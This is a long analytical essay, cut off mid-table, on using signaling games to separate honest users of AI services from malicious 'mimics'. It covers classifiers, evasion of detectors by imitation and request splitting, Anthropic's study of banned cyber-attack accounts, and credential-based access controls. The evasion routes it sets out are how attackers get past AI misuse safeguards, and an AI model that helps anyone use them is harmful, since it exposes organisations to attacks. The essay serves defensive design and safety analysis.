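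This analysis takes p as given, but the defender's policy may affect how many mimics turn up. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) models a device that receives commands from a cloud server that an attacker may have taken over. How hard the attacker fights for the server depends on what its commands can achieve, and the outcome of that fight determines p. An AI provider's policy could affect p in a similar way. Mimics gain nothing on average in the hybrid equilibrium, so even a small setup cost would deter some of them. But if their share fell below 1 percent, the defender would start serving everyone, and mimics would have a reason to return.

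### Which equilibrium to expect

When 2 percent of senders are mimics and signals can be any size, the running example has many equilibria. The defender might refuse everyone, require a signal of 4.5, or stay in the hybrid equilibrium at size 1. Each can persist if the defender assumes that anyone who sends an unusual signal is a mimic, because then nobody sends one and the defender never learns that the assumption was wrong.

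In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion*, a test for discarding equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. The test applies to signals that nobody sends in the equilibrium. If a mimic would do worse by sending such a signal than in the equilibrium, even if the defender responded in the way the mimic would like best, the defender should conclude that whoever sends it is honest. If honest users would then gain by sending it, the equilibrium fails the test. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents this reasoning as an implicit speech in which the sender points out that the other type would have no reason to send the same signal.

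Suppose the defender refuses everybody and one user sends a signal of 3.4. A mimic would give up 102 to send it and get service worth 100, so it would lose even if the defender granted the request. The defender should therefore treat the user as honest, and the honest user gains 3.2, so refusing everybody fails the test. The same signal rules out the hybrid equilibrium at size 1 and the separating equilibrium at 4.5, since both leave an honest user with only 1. Only the equilibrium with the smallest separating signal, 3.33, passes. According to Wolitzky, the criterion also selects the smallest separating signal in Spence's model when there are two types of worker.

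When mimics are below the 1 percent threshold, the equilibrium in which the defender serves everybody without asking for a signal also passes the test. Honest users already get the full 10, so no signal could leave them better off. In Spence's model, by contrast, a productive worker who stands out from the crowd earns a higher wage. The equilibrium at 3.33 passes the test too, although honest users are much worse off in it.

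The criterion can also allow pointless requirements. Suppose mimics are rare, and the defender serves everyone who fills in a form of size 1 and refuses everyone else. The form lowers each honest user's payoff by 2, and the defender learns nothing from it because every mimic fills it in too. The defender may still believe that a person who skips the form is a mimic. The criterion can't rule out that belief, because a mimic would gain by skipping the form if the defender served them anyway.

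The criterion is also too weak when mimics are common and the only signal has size 1. A mimic would gain 70 if the defender granted a request with that signal, so the defender can still suspect anyone who sends it and refuse everybody. Banks and Sobel (1987) developed stricter tests, including D1, which compares how often the defender would have to grant such requests before each type wanted to send the signal. The defender would have to grant 20 percent of them for honest users and 30 percent for mimics. Any response that would attract mimics would therefore attract honest users too, so D1 requires the defender to treat the sender as honest, and the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everybody fails. If k_M were 15, mimics would need only 15 percent, and the defender could reasonably suspect anyone who signaled.

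These tests rely heavily on reasoning about events that never happen. Wolitzky mentions the Stiglitz critique, which is that if senders can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them. More recent work avoids the problem by using models in which senders occasionally try unusual signals and receivers learn from experience who sends them. In 2021, Clark and Fudenberg used such a model to derive a test that rejects every equilibrium Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rejects, and some others.

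Simulated evolution produced a different result. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, studied a game in which a needy or healthy child can accept a penalty to send a signal, and a parent decides whether to give the child a resource. They generated 1,000 random versions in which the penalty was large enough to separate the types. They started each version from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and let the more successful strategies spread. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting points led to separation. Hybrid equilibria emerged more often in games with smaller penalties, and were far more common than separation when both a low-penalty and a high-penalty signal were available.

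In that model, behaviour near the hybrid equilibrium can also circle around it without settling. A defender in a similar situation might see copying rise, refuse more requests, see copying fall and relax again. But nobody in these simulations plans ahead or sets the level of signal required. An AI provider can announce that it requires a signal of 3.4, so it has less reason to worry about which equilibrium would emerge on its own.

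### Honest signals that cost nothing

Even the least burdensome separating signal in the running example uses up 6.67 of the 10 that access is worth to an honest user. Biologists once had a theory, Amotz Zahavi's *handicap principle*, that honesty always needs this kind of waste. Under this theory, a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest senders need not lose anything by signaling. In their simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its true one without loss, but a higher claim is fatal, so every animal reports its true quality. The signals stay honest because of how much an animal would lose by exaggerating. They also constructed examples in which the loss changes smoothly with the signal, and honest animals lose almost nothing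 as long as the loss rises steeply for any animal that overstates its quality.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended this to a broad class of games in which quality varies continuously. They proved that honest signals can be costly, free or even beneficial to the sender in a stable equilibrium. A nurse's licence, for example, benefits a nurse, who needs it for work anyway, but is costly for someone who would have to train for years to get one. The proof shows that suitable costs can exist, but a defender still has to find a signal that has them. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, an experiment with human participants, tested whether costs to high-quality senders are enough to produce honesty and found that the costs have to differ by type.

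One way to create such a difference is to ask for evidence that honest users already have. A person who wants help scanning a website for weaknesses could prove that they control it by placing a code on one of its pages. The owner can do this in a minute, but an outsider would first have to break in, which is what they wanted help with. Identity checks work partly this way. Imitating an honest user is then only as hard as the easiest way to steal, forge or borrow the evidence. The evidence also has to bear on the person's purpose, since a dishonest employee may control the website too.

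Forgeries won't disappear completely if checking uses any of the defender's resources. As in Fearon's model, a defender that never finds a fake has no reason to keep looking.

### Penalties for lying

Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows, whose black bibs signal how well they fight. A bib takes little energy to grow, but other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen can't test a male's signal this way, because the quality of his genes shows only later, in the offspring. Signals that are easy to produce can therefore be reliable when the receiver can check them and punish lies, or when both sides want the same thing.

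The defender could do what the sparrows do. Suppose it serves anyone who claims to have a legitimate purpose, investigates afterwards and imposes a penalty F on anyone it finds guilty. If it catches a mimic with probability d, the claim costs the mimic d·F on average. If it wrongly punishes an honest user with probability f, the same claim costs the honest user f·F. Separation requires

d·F ≥ v_M and f·F ≤ v_H,

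and some penalty satisfies both only if d/f ≥ v_M/v_H. This is the cost-to-value condition again, with the chances of punishment in place of the signaling costs.

If the defender catches one mimic in ten, the penalty has to be at least 1,000 to deter mimics. Honest users lose nothing as long as the defender never punishes them by mistake. If it wrongly punishes 0.5 percent of them, each expects to lose 5, which is half of what the service is worth. At 2 percent, they expect to lose 20 and stop asking. Changing the penalty wouldn't help, because any penalty large enough to deter mimics would also deter honest users. Lachmann and colleagues found the same thing for sparrows. Honest birds lose nothing by signaling unless other birds often misread their bibs, which leads to harmful fights.

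The penalty must also be large enough to deter mimicry. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, but a banned attacker loses only what it takes to open another account. If that loss is 50, even certain detection won't deter a mimic who values access at 100. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to need costly signals when they meet only once, when nobody can verify a claim, and when the gains from lying exceed the likely punishment. All three conditions can apply to a stranger who opens a new account to ask for help with an attack.

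But mimics can't reduce a penalty set by somebody else as easily as they can reduce the cost of producing a signal, although they can try to avoid getting caught. When the cost lies in producing the signal, mimics have a strong incentive to lower it, and in the running example a fall in k_M from 30 to 15 is enough to end separation.

### Phone apps, honeypots and flooded networks

Security researchers have derived similar conditions for games with other kinds of attackers. *Analyzing Defense Strategies Against Mobile Information Leakages* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2019) studies phone apps that read motion sensors. Apps can use these sensors without asking permission, and a malicious app may be able to work out private information, such as bank login details, from the readings. In the game, an app makes a normal request or a suspicious one, such as a request for unusually frequent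 readings, and a defence program on the phone allows or blocks it.

Kumari and colleagues prove that this game has no separating equilibrium. If only malicious apps made suspicious requests, the program would block those and allow normal ones, so a malicious app would do better by making a normal request. It can easily do so because processing a normal request takes the same resources for both kinds of app. When both kinds make the same request, the program should block it if the share of malicious apps is at least κ/(β + κ + φ), where κ is the loss from blocking an honest app, β is the gain from blocking a malicious one, and φ is the loss from allowing a malicious one. This is the rule from the basic game, with κ in place of b and β + φ in place of h.

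The result depends on how much a malicious app gains from normal data. In the payoffs, an allowed normal request is valuable to the app, but according to the paper, such a request would probably not provide enough data for an attack. If it doesn't, malicious apps would have much less reason to behave normally.

In the honeypot game in *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015), the defender sends the signals. It runs a network of real computers and honeypots, which are decoys that let it observe an attack, and it can describe either kind of machine as the other without penalty. The attacker reads the description and chooses whether to attack. It wants to hit the real computers and avoid the decoys, and the defender wants the opposite, so there is no separating equilibrium. If descriptions were accurate, the defender would gain by switching them.

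In the pooling equilibria that Pawlick and Zhu find, the attacker ignores the defender's descriptions of the machines and decides whether to attack based on the proportion of honeypots. With their numbers, it attacks every machine when 40 percent are honeypots and none when 41 percent are. They then add a detector that, with some probability, gives the attacker evidence of a lie. The detector can eliminate the equilibria in which neither side randomizes. It can also leave the defender better off, perhaps because an attacker who can catch lies has more reason to believe the descriptions that aren't flagged.

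*Strategic Defense against Stealthy Link Flooding Attacks* (Aydeger, Manshaei and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which the two types can separate. The attacker wants to cut a server off from the internet by overloading the connections around it. Hijacked computers, or bots, first send probing packets to map the network. The defender can make the map inaccurate by changing the routes, but this slows everyone's traffic. In one kind of equilibrium, bots send probes and legitimate users send ordinary traffic, so the defender can identify the bots by their probes.

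The bots don't imitate legitimate users in this equilibrium because ordinary traffic gets them nothing, while a probe still has some value to them even if the defender changes the routes. In the running example's terms, v_M is zero for the honest-looking action, so the cost-to-value condition holds even if copying costs almost nothing. An AI provider gets the same advantage if it can make its answers to ordinary requests useful to honest users but useless to attackers.

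Legitimate users get the same payoff in this game whatever they send, so there is always another equilibrium in which both they and the bots send probes. Aydeger and colleagues used an emulated network with 20 switches to test a defence based on the game. It protected the network about as well as changing the routes at regular intervals and caused much less disruption.

The assumption that ordinary traffic is worthless to the attacker holds only while the bots are mapping the network. In the second stage of the attack, they flood the connections with low-volume traffic that looks legitimate. The attacker then needs to send the same kind of traffic as honest users, so looking for probes no longer identifies the bots.

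## What a user's behaviour reveals, and how imitation weakens it

People choose what they tell an AI system, but they also leave traces that are harder to control, such as the order of their requests, the targets they name and what they do after a step fails. A defender can train a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into groups, on these traces to flag requests that look malicious. The flag is a signal that senders influence but don't fully control. Its quality depends on the detection rate d, which is the share of mimics' requests that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of honest requests that it flags by mistake.

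### What one flag is worth

Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this problem. After a flag, the odds that the sender is a mimic are

(odds before the flag) × d/f.

The factor d/f is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often mimics trigger the flag than honest users do.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 95 percent of malicious requests and 0.5 percent of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 190, but only about 1.9 percent of flagged requests are malicious. In a million requests, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 honest ones.

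The classifier can still be useful. In the running example, the defender should refuse anyone who is more than 1 percent likely to be a mimic, so it should refuse flagged requests even though 98 percent of them are honest. Refusing them gives up about 5,000 in benefits and avoids 95 × 99 = 9,405 in harm. If the false-positive rate were 1 percent instead, only 0.94 percent of flags would be correct, and the defender would do better to ignore the classifier and serve everybody.

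A much larger share of the same classifier's flags are correct where mimics are common. If mimics make up 2 percent of 1,000 senders, it flags 19 of the 20 mimics and about 5 of the 980 honest users, so roughly 80 percent of its flags are correct. With only users' words as evidence, the defender had to refuse everyone. With the classifier, it can serve 975 honest users and one mimic, for a gain of about 876. On a test set that is half malicious, 99.5 percent of the flags would be correct, so a developer who reports that figure may be reporting the effect of the test set's high share of mimics more than the quality of the classifier.

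A second classifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same rates, and one malicious request in 10,000, a request that both flag would have about a 78 percent chance of being malicious. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the second flag adds much less.

### How imitation limits every detector

A mimic can lower d by behaving more like an honest user. The table gives invented figures for what people ask a coding assistant to do.

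| Kind of request | Honest users | Mimics | Mimics who copy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing ordinary code | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Scanning their own network | 9% | 30% | 19.5% |
| Scanning somebody else's network | 1% | 50% | 25.5% |

Any detector that looks at these requests comes down to a list of the kinds it flags. If it flags both kinds of scan, it catches 80 percent of mimics' requests and 10 percent of honest ones, a gap of 70 points. If it flags only the last kind, the figures are 50 and 1 percent, a gap of 49 points. No other list does better than 70. Statisticians call this largest possible gap the *total variation distance*, or statistical distance, between the two groups' behaviour. For every detector,

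d − f ≤ statistical distance.

Flagging at random some of the time doesn't help, because it only averages the gaps of different lists.

Mimics who draw half of their requests from the honest pattern cut the distance to 35 points. If they copy it perfectly, the distance is zero, so d equals f for every detector and a flag doesn't change the odds. More computing power or training data can't fix that. The defender would have to observe something the mimics haven't copied.

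The bound applies to the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. If one mimic in 100 makes a mistake that no honest user ever makes, the distance may be only one percentage point, but a defender who sees this rare mistake can be certain the user is a mimic.

David Wagner and Paolo Soto introduced the term "mimicry attack" for this problem in 2002. They studied intrusion detectors that learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it departs from that pattern. They showed that an attacker could disguise an intrusion as normal behaviour, and demonstrated this against a published detector. A detector that caught the original attack could therefore miss a disguised version with the same effect.

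In the table, though, mimics who copy half the time spend much of their effort on ordinary code they don't need. Even so, *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the equilibrium favours the attacker when the defender's budget is limited and there are many ways to hide an intent.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

The detection rates so far assume that future mimics will resemble the ones in the training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what happens when they don't. They trained detectors on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, using one collection of harmless prompts and one of malicious prompts for each detector. Accuracy was above 98 percent on new prompts from the same collections. On two malicious collections not used in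 training, the detectors identified between 0 and 43 percent of the prompts as malicious, depending on the model and the training data.

To find out what the detectors had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The detectors still labelled 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts malicious. When the researchers also rephrased the prompts, the detectors classified 83 to 100 percent correctly. They also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The detectors had mostly learned phrasing and vocabulary, which a mimic can easily change.

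More varied training data seems to help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts, trained similar detectors on all but one collection at a time, and tested them on the one left out. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on familiar collections and 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

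Many of the collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can score well by recognising where a prompt comes from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict only a prompt's collection, and it identified the right one 96.6 percent of the time. Common remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap. The detectors still beat Prompt-Guard 2 and LlamaGuard, two existing safety filters, at the same false-positive rate on attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs.

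The drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose the scores of malicious and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the defender sets its threshold so that 0.5 percent of honest requests are flagged. The detection rate is then about 88 percent at an AUC of 0.996 and about 25 percent at 0.912. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the share of flags that are correct falls from 1.7 to 0.5 percent, crossing the running example's 1 percent threshold. The defender should therefore refuse flagged requests on familiar data but ignore the flags on unfamiliar data.

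Neither study involved attackers who were trying to evade these detectors. The unfamiliar prompts differed only because other people had collected them for other purposes. Attackers who adapted their imitation to the detectors would probably lower the detection rate even further.

### Why a longer history helps

One request usually reveals little, but small differences add up over many requests. Suppose honest security testers ask about systems outside their own company in 10 percent of their requests, and mimics do so in 13 percent. The statistical distance for a single request is only 3 percentage points, so no detector can reliably tell the two groups apart from one request.

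Over 100 requests, the average honest tester makes 10 such requests and the average mimic makes 13. Chance typically moves the count up or down by about 3. If the defender flags everyone with 12 or more, it flags about 66 percent of mimics and 30 percent of honest testers, a gap of 36 points, compared with 3 points for a single request. Over 10,000 requests, the averages are 1,000 and 1,300, while chance moves the count by only about 30. A threshold of 1,144 would then separate the two groups almost without error.

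The mimic can respond by making fewer suspicious requests. To stay as hard to detect as before, it has to keep the number of extra ones within what chance could produce, and that limit grows only with the square root of the total number of requests. In this example, the limit is 3 extra requests out of 100 and 30 out of 10,000. The mimic can do ten times as much harm over the longer run, but the share of extra requests has to fall from 3 percent to 0.3 percent.

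This is the *square-root law* from research on covert communication. In 2013, Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved a version of it for radio channels. A sender who hides a message in the channel's noise can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel without being noticed. The same reasoning applies to user histories. If a share ε of a mimic's n actions are harmful, the statistical distance between its history and an honest one grows roughly in proportion to ε√n until it nears its maximum. To keep that distance small, the mimic must reduce ε in proportion to 1/√n, so its total number of harmful actions, εn, can grow only in proportion to √n.

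The law is most useful against people who need many answers, such as spammers or someone attacking many companies. It offers little protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm. It also depends on several conditions that an AI provider may not meet.

First of all, the defender has to know what honest behaviour looks like. If some honest testers ask about outside systems 5 percent of the time and others 15 percent, a mimic at 13 percent resembles the second group however long the defender watches. The harmful actions also have to leave some trace, since a perfect copy can continue forever. (At the other extreme, if honest users never do a certain thing, a mimic gives itself away the first time it does it.)

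The defender also has to know which requests come from the same person. Someone who spreads 10,000 requests over 100 accounts can hide 3 extra ones in each, or 300 in total, instead of the 30 they could hide in a single account. An attacker can even take over an honest user's account, and a defender who judges it by its history will then be judging the victim's behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole keys that gave a victim's software access to an AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

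### What 832 banned accounts looked like

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the attacker's profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

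Investigators have traditionally judged attackers by their skill and by how many techniques they use, but neither predicted risk well here. The correlation with risk was 0.27 for the number of techniques and 0.28 for technical skill, after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice. Each accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in risk. It also made no difference whether attackers used a chat window, a programming tool or a direct connection to the model. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, close to the most skilled attackers' average of about 20, because AI can now do much of the technical work.

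GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign, got the maximum risk score of 100. But it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones, so a defender who only counted techniques would have had no reason to single it out. It differed in the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry an attack through many stages with little human direction. The sequence of actions was more revealing than the number of techniques, and a defender can see a sequence only by looking at requests together.

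The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network after a break-in. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this, only 6.5 percent of the total, had an average score of 56.4, modestly higher than the 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues expect markers like this to become less useful as more attackers use AI inside the networks they have broken into. They report that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

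The study's biggest limitation for telling mimics from honest users is that its data include no honest users. It compares more dangerous attackers with less dangerous ones, so it can't provide a false-positive rate or a likelihood ratio for any of these behaviours. Honest users can show the same behaviours. Penetration testers, for example, move laterally through networks because their clients pay them to. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it probably misses the best mimics.

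Sometimes the same person is both an honest user and an attacker. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for properly reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, those reports were honest work, and nobody could have inferred the extortion from them.

### Signaling games with a detector

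So far, d and f have depended on the classifier and on how well mimics copy honest users. In a game, senders also choose their messages with the detector in mind, and the defender decides how far to trust the detector. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) model such a game in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, which extends the honeypot game Pawlick and Zhu published in 2015.

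The sender has one of two types and sends one of two messages, neither of which directly affects payoffs. A detector then raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and α if it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then guesses the sender's type. The detector can be software or can represent the cues that liars give off unintentionally. If alarms are equally likely for lies and truths, the model reduces to ordinary cheap talk. If the detector is perfect, the receiver always learns the sender's type.

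The receiver wants to guess correctly, and both types of sender want it to guess wrongly, so there is again no separating equilibrium. The outcome depends on how common each type is. When one type is very common, the receiver ignores the message and the alarm and acts on the base rate, just as the defender with a 1 percent false-positive rate ignored its classifier. When the types are more evenly mixed, the receiver uses the alarm, and senders tell the truth some of the time.

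In the paper's worked example, a company with real computers and honeypots again faces an attacker, but here it makes machines look busy or idle instead of describing them. The attacker's detector flags 90 percent of disguised machines and, falsely, 30 percent of undisguised ones. If fewer than 19 percent of the machines are honeypots, the attacker attacks everything, regardless of the detector's result. If 28 percent are honeypots, the company makes about half of them look busy and about 9 percent of its real computers look idle, so about 79 percent of all machines look like what they are. The attacker then trusts a machine's appearance if the detector raises no alarm and usually distrusts it if there is one.

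The kind of mistake a detector makes also matters. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector *aggressive* if it catches many lies but raises many false alarms, and *conservative* if it raises few false alarms but misses many lies. They proved that when the receiver values correct guesses about both types equally, and the base rate isn't extreme, senders tell the truth at least half the time with an aggressive detector and at most half the time with a conservative one. In their numerical experiments, the receiver did best with a detector that had equal rates of missed lies and false alarms.

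As in the 2015 game, a better detector can benefit the deceiver, which here is the company. If 10 percent of its machines are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores the alarms and attacks everything, including all the real computers. With a better detector, the attacker acts on the alarms and attacks less often, which leaves the company better off.

Some of this doesn't transfer to an AI service. Honest users want the defender to recognise them, while both types of sender in this game want the receiver to be wrong. The result that separation is impossible therefore doesn't apply to a defender who serves honest users. The model also fixes the detector's accuracy in advance. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), which restates the model, states explicitly that neither player can control the probability of an alarm. A mimic who learns to behave like an honest user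 has some control over it, so β would fall as imitation improved.

*LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) gives the sender partial control over the message. The sender chooses the instructions for a language model, which then writes the message with some randomness. The receiver scores the message on the linguistic features it notices, then decides whether to trust it by comparing how likely that score is for an honest sender and for a deceptive one. Receivers notice different features, and Zhu calls the resulting gaps "systematic blindness" because a receiver can't use a feature it never notices, even if it would be obvious to someone else.

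This refines the distance bound, because a mimic has to match honest users only in what the defender looks at. If the defender examines something new, the distance can grow again, at least until the mimics learn to copy that too. Zhu considers making receivers aware of more features, penalising deceptive instructions, and changing the mix of receivers until all senders find it best to write harmless messages. Greater awareness and higher penalties reduced successful phishing in Zhu's simulations, but the simulations don't show how quickly real attackers would catch up.

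### Combining a detector with a costly signal

A detector too weak to sort people by itself can still make a costly signal work. In the running example with k_M at 15, no signal is enough on its own, because honest users drop out before mimics do. Suppose the defender adds a classifier that flags half of the mimics who send the signal and 1 percent of the honest users. The defender then grants only requests that carry the signal and aren't flagged.

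A mimic now has only a 50 percent chance of success, so it stays away if

k_M·e ≥ (1 − d)v_M, which means e ≥ 50/15 = 3.33.

An honest user succeeds 99 percent of the time, and sends the signal if

k_H·e ≤ (1 − f)v_H, which means e ≤ 9.9/2 = 4.95.

Any signal between 3.33 and 4.95 separates the two types again. This range comes from the cost-to-value condition, with each type's value reduced by its chance of being flagged. If 2 percent of 1,000 senders are mimics and the defender asks for a signal of 4, all 980 honest users send it and no mimics do. The defender then serves the roughly 970 honest users who aren't flagged. Without the classifier, the defender would have refused everyone.

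However, perfect separation lasts only if the defender has to obey the flags, even when it believes they are wrong. If only honest users send the signal, every flag is a false positive, and the defender knows it. The defender would then rather grant a flagged request and gain 1 than refuse it and gain nothing. Mimics who expect this can send the signal too and gain 100 − 60 = 40 each. A classifier that blocks requests automatically, with nobody able to overrule it, would prevent this.

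A defender who can't commit to a policy in advance ends up in a hybrid equilibrium, which in this example is nearly as good for it as committing. About 1 percent of the mimics send the signal, so that one in 100 flagged senders is a mimic. At that rate the defender is indifferent between granting and refusing flagged requests, and it grants a fifth of them. These mimics succeed 60 percent of the time, which just covers what they spend on the signal. The defender gains about 960 per 1,000 senders, compared with 970 if it could commit.

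At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier has to catch only about 26 percent of mimics for a separating signal to exist. If scores follow the same bell curves as before, a detector with the AUC of 0.912 that Fomin measured on unfamiliar data would catch about 34 percent, and any signal between 4.4 and 4.95 would then separate honest users from mimics. A modest improvement in imitation could undo this, because at a detection rate of 25 percent honest users would again drop out before the mimics did.

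## Identity checks and vetted access as signals

A credential is a signal that a third party vouches for. A passport office, employer or certification body has already checked something about the person, so the defender doesn't have to rely on the person's words. The cost-to-value condition still applies, so a credential separates honest users from mimics only if getting it costs a mimic more than access is worth and costs an honest user less.

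A mimic can forge, steal or rent a credential instead of earning it. Suppose a professional licence would cost a mimic 400 to earn, 150 to forge and 120 to steal. If access is worth 100, none of these is worthwhile. But if one licence holder is willing to rent theirs out for 40, the licence no longer deters the mimic, and making it harder to forge won't help. Deterrence depends on the cheapest route, which the defender may not know.

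The next table applies this to some common credentials. The routes listed are judgments about which would be easiest, because nobody publishes reliable prices for most of them.

| Credential | Cost to an honest user | Likely cheapest route for a mimic | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | Minutes, and some privacy | Using their own ID, or paying somebody else to pass the check | Who opened the account |
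| Business registration | Almost nothing for an existing firm | Registering a shell company | That a firm exists |
| Security certification | Months of study, unless they already have it | Recruiting somebody who has it | Skill |
| Report from an earlier security test | Little for a working tester | Forging a document with the names blacked out | Past work |
| Hardware security key | The price of the key | Buying one too | That the registered key is present |
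| Permission from a system's owner | An email or a contract | Forging it, or taking over the owner's account | That this test is authorised |

Only the last row provides much information about intent. A mimic with a clean record can pass an ID check under their own name, and a hacking certification shows only that its holder is skilled at hacking.

Identity is still worth knowing, because it allows heavier penalties than closing an account. Suppose a mimic values access at 100 and would lose 400 if prosecuted under their real name. A 25 percent chance of getting caught is then enough to deter them. But if the account is in someone else's name, most of the penalty falls on that person, and the mimic loses little more than the account.

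### Wybitul's access controls

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a safety system based on credentials. Its opening example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Either a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system might ask it. Existing safeguards try to tell these users apart by examining the request and the chat history. The user writes both, so an attacker can fabricate them.

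In the proposal, experts divide a field's knowledge into categories by risk, and each category has its own check. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everybody, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. The system refuses grey-zone requests by default and tells users which check would unlock the answer. This makes it harder to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, as GTG-1002 did with its attacks, because the pieces need a credential too. Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may break down into pieces that harmless work also requires.

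The paper puts the one-time cost of an ID check at under $2 per user, although the price it cites, from the payments company Stripe, starts at $2. A cost that small would not deter anyone planning a serious attack. Wybitul expects these checks to work mainly by leaving a record for investigators, which deters people who fear being traced.

A credential also does nothing unless the system notices that a request requires one. Wybitul considers three ways to do this:

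- The provider could train separate models and give each user one that lacks the knowledge they aren't cleared for. This would be very hard to get around, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- A single model could keep each category of knowledge in its own module, and an outside mechanism would check the user's clearance whenever that module switched on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody has tested this design for the purpose.
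- A classifier could read the model's output and ask for a credential when it recognises a restricted category. Such classifiers already exist, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they watch, and attackers can exploit the gap.

With the third option, a mimic who can't get the credential can still try to disguise what the request is about, rather than who is making it.

Wybitul argues that access controls are a clear improvement where the system would otherwise refuse, since honest users can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. That seems right for users, but the defender may now serve mimics it used to refuse. Take the case where 2 percent of 1,000 senders are mimics and the defender refuses everyone. If 700 of the 980 honest users get the credential, serving credential holders is worthwhile only if at most 7 of the 20 mimics get it too.

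A check has to stop a larger share of mimics when the system would otherwise answer than when it would otherwise refuse. When 0.5 percent of senders are mimics, serving everybody gains the defender 500 per 1,000 requests. If the defender requires a credential and 700 of the 995 honest users get one, it gains 502 when two of the five mimics also get through and 403 when three do. The check therefore has to stop at least three of the five for the defender to end up even slightly better off. Wybitul recognises that using access controls this way always burdens honest users, but argues that it is already justified in pathogen biology.

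Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every query about pathogens would add friction to 0.85 percent of queries. The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose labels contained fragments such as "microb", "viral" and "patho", leaving out any that also contained fragments such as "agric" or "nutri". A similar search for all of biology gave 2.98 percent. For comparison, Wybitul notes that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters for dangerous requests and answers, wrongly refuse about 0.5 percent of queries.

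The 0.85 percent figure could be too high or too low. The search fragments include "neuro" and "cell", which must match many topics unrelated to pathogens. But the search also misses questions about viruses in conversations filed under homework help, and the sample excludes businesses and laboratories that connect to the model through their own software. Even if such queries are a small share of the total, they can make up much of one person's work. A student may face verification once a year, while a virologist could face it throughout the day.

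Still, sorting by topic works well in the model. Suppose 100 of a million queries come from mimics, and all 100 are about pathogens. Mimics send only 0.01 percent of all queries, so the defender would serve everybody if it couldn't tell topics apart. But they send about 1.2 percent of the 8,500 queries in the restricted category, which is over the 1 percent threshold. The defender can ask for credentials there without checking the other 991,500 queries.

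### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic now both run programmes like this for cybersecurity. OpenAI's is Trusted Access for Cyber, whose tiers it now calls Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The table gives the terms each company set out in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for review |
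|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | No fixed time |
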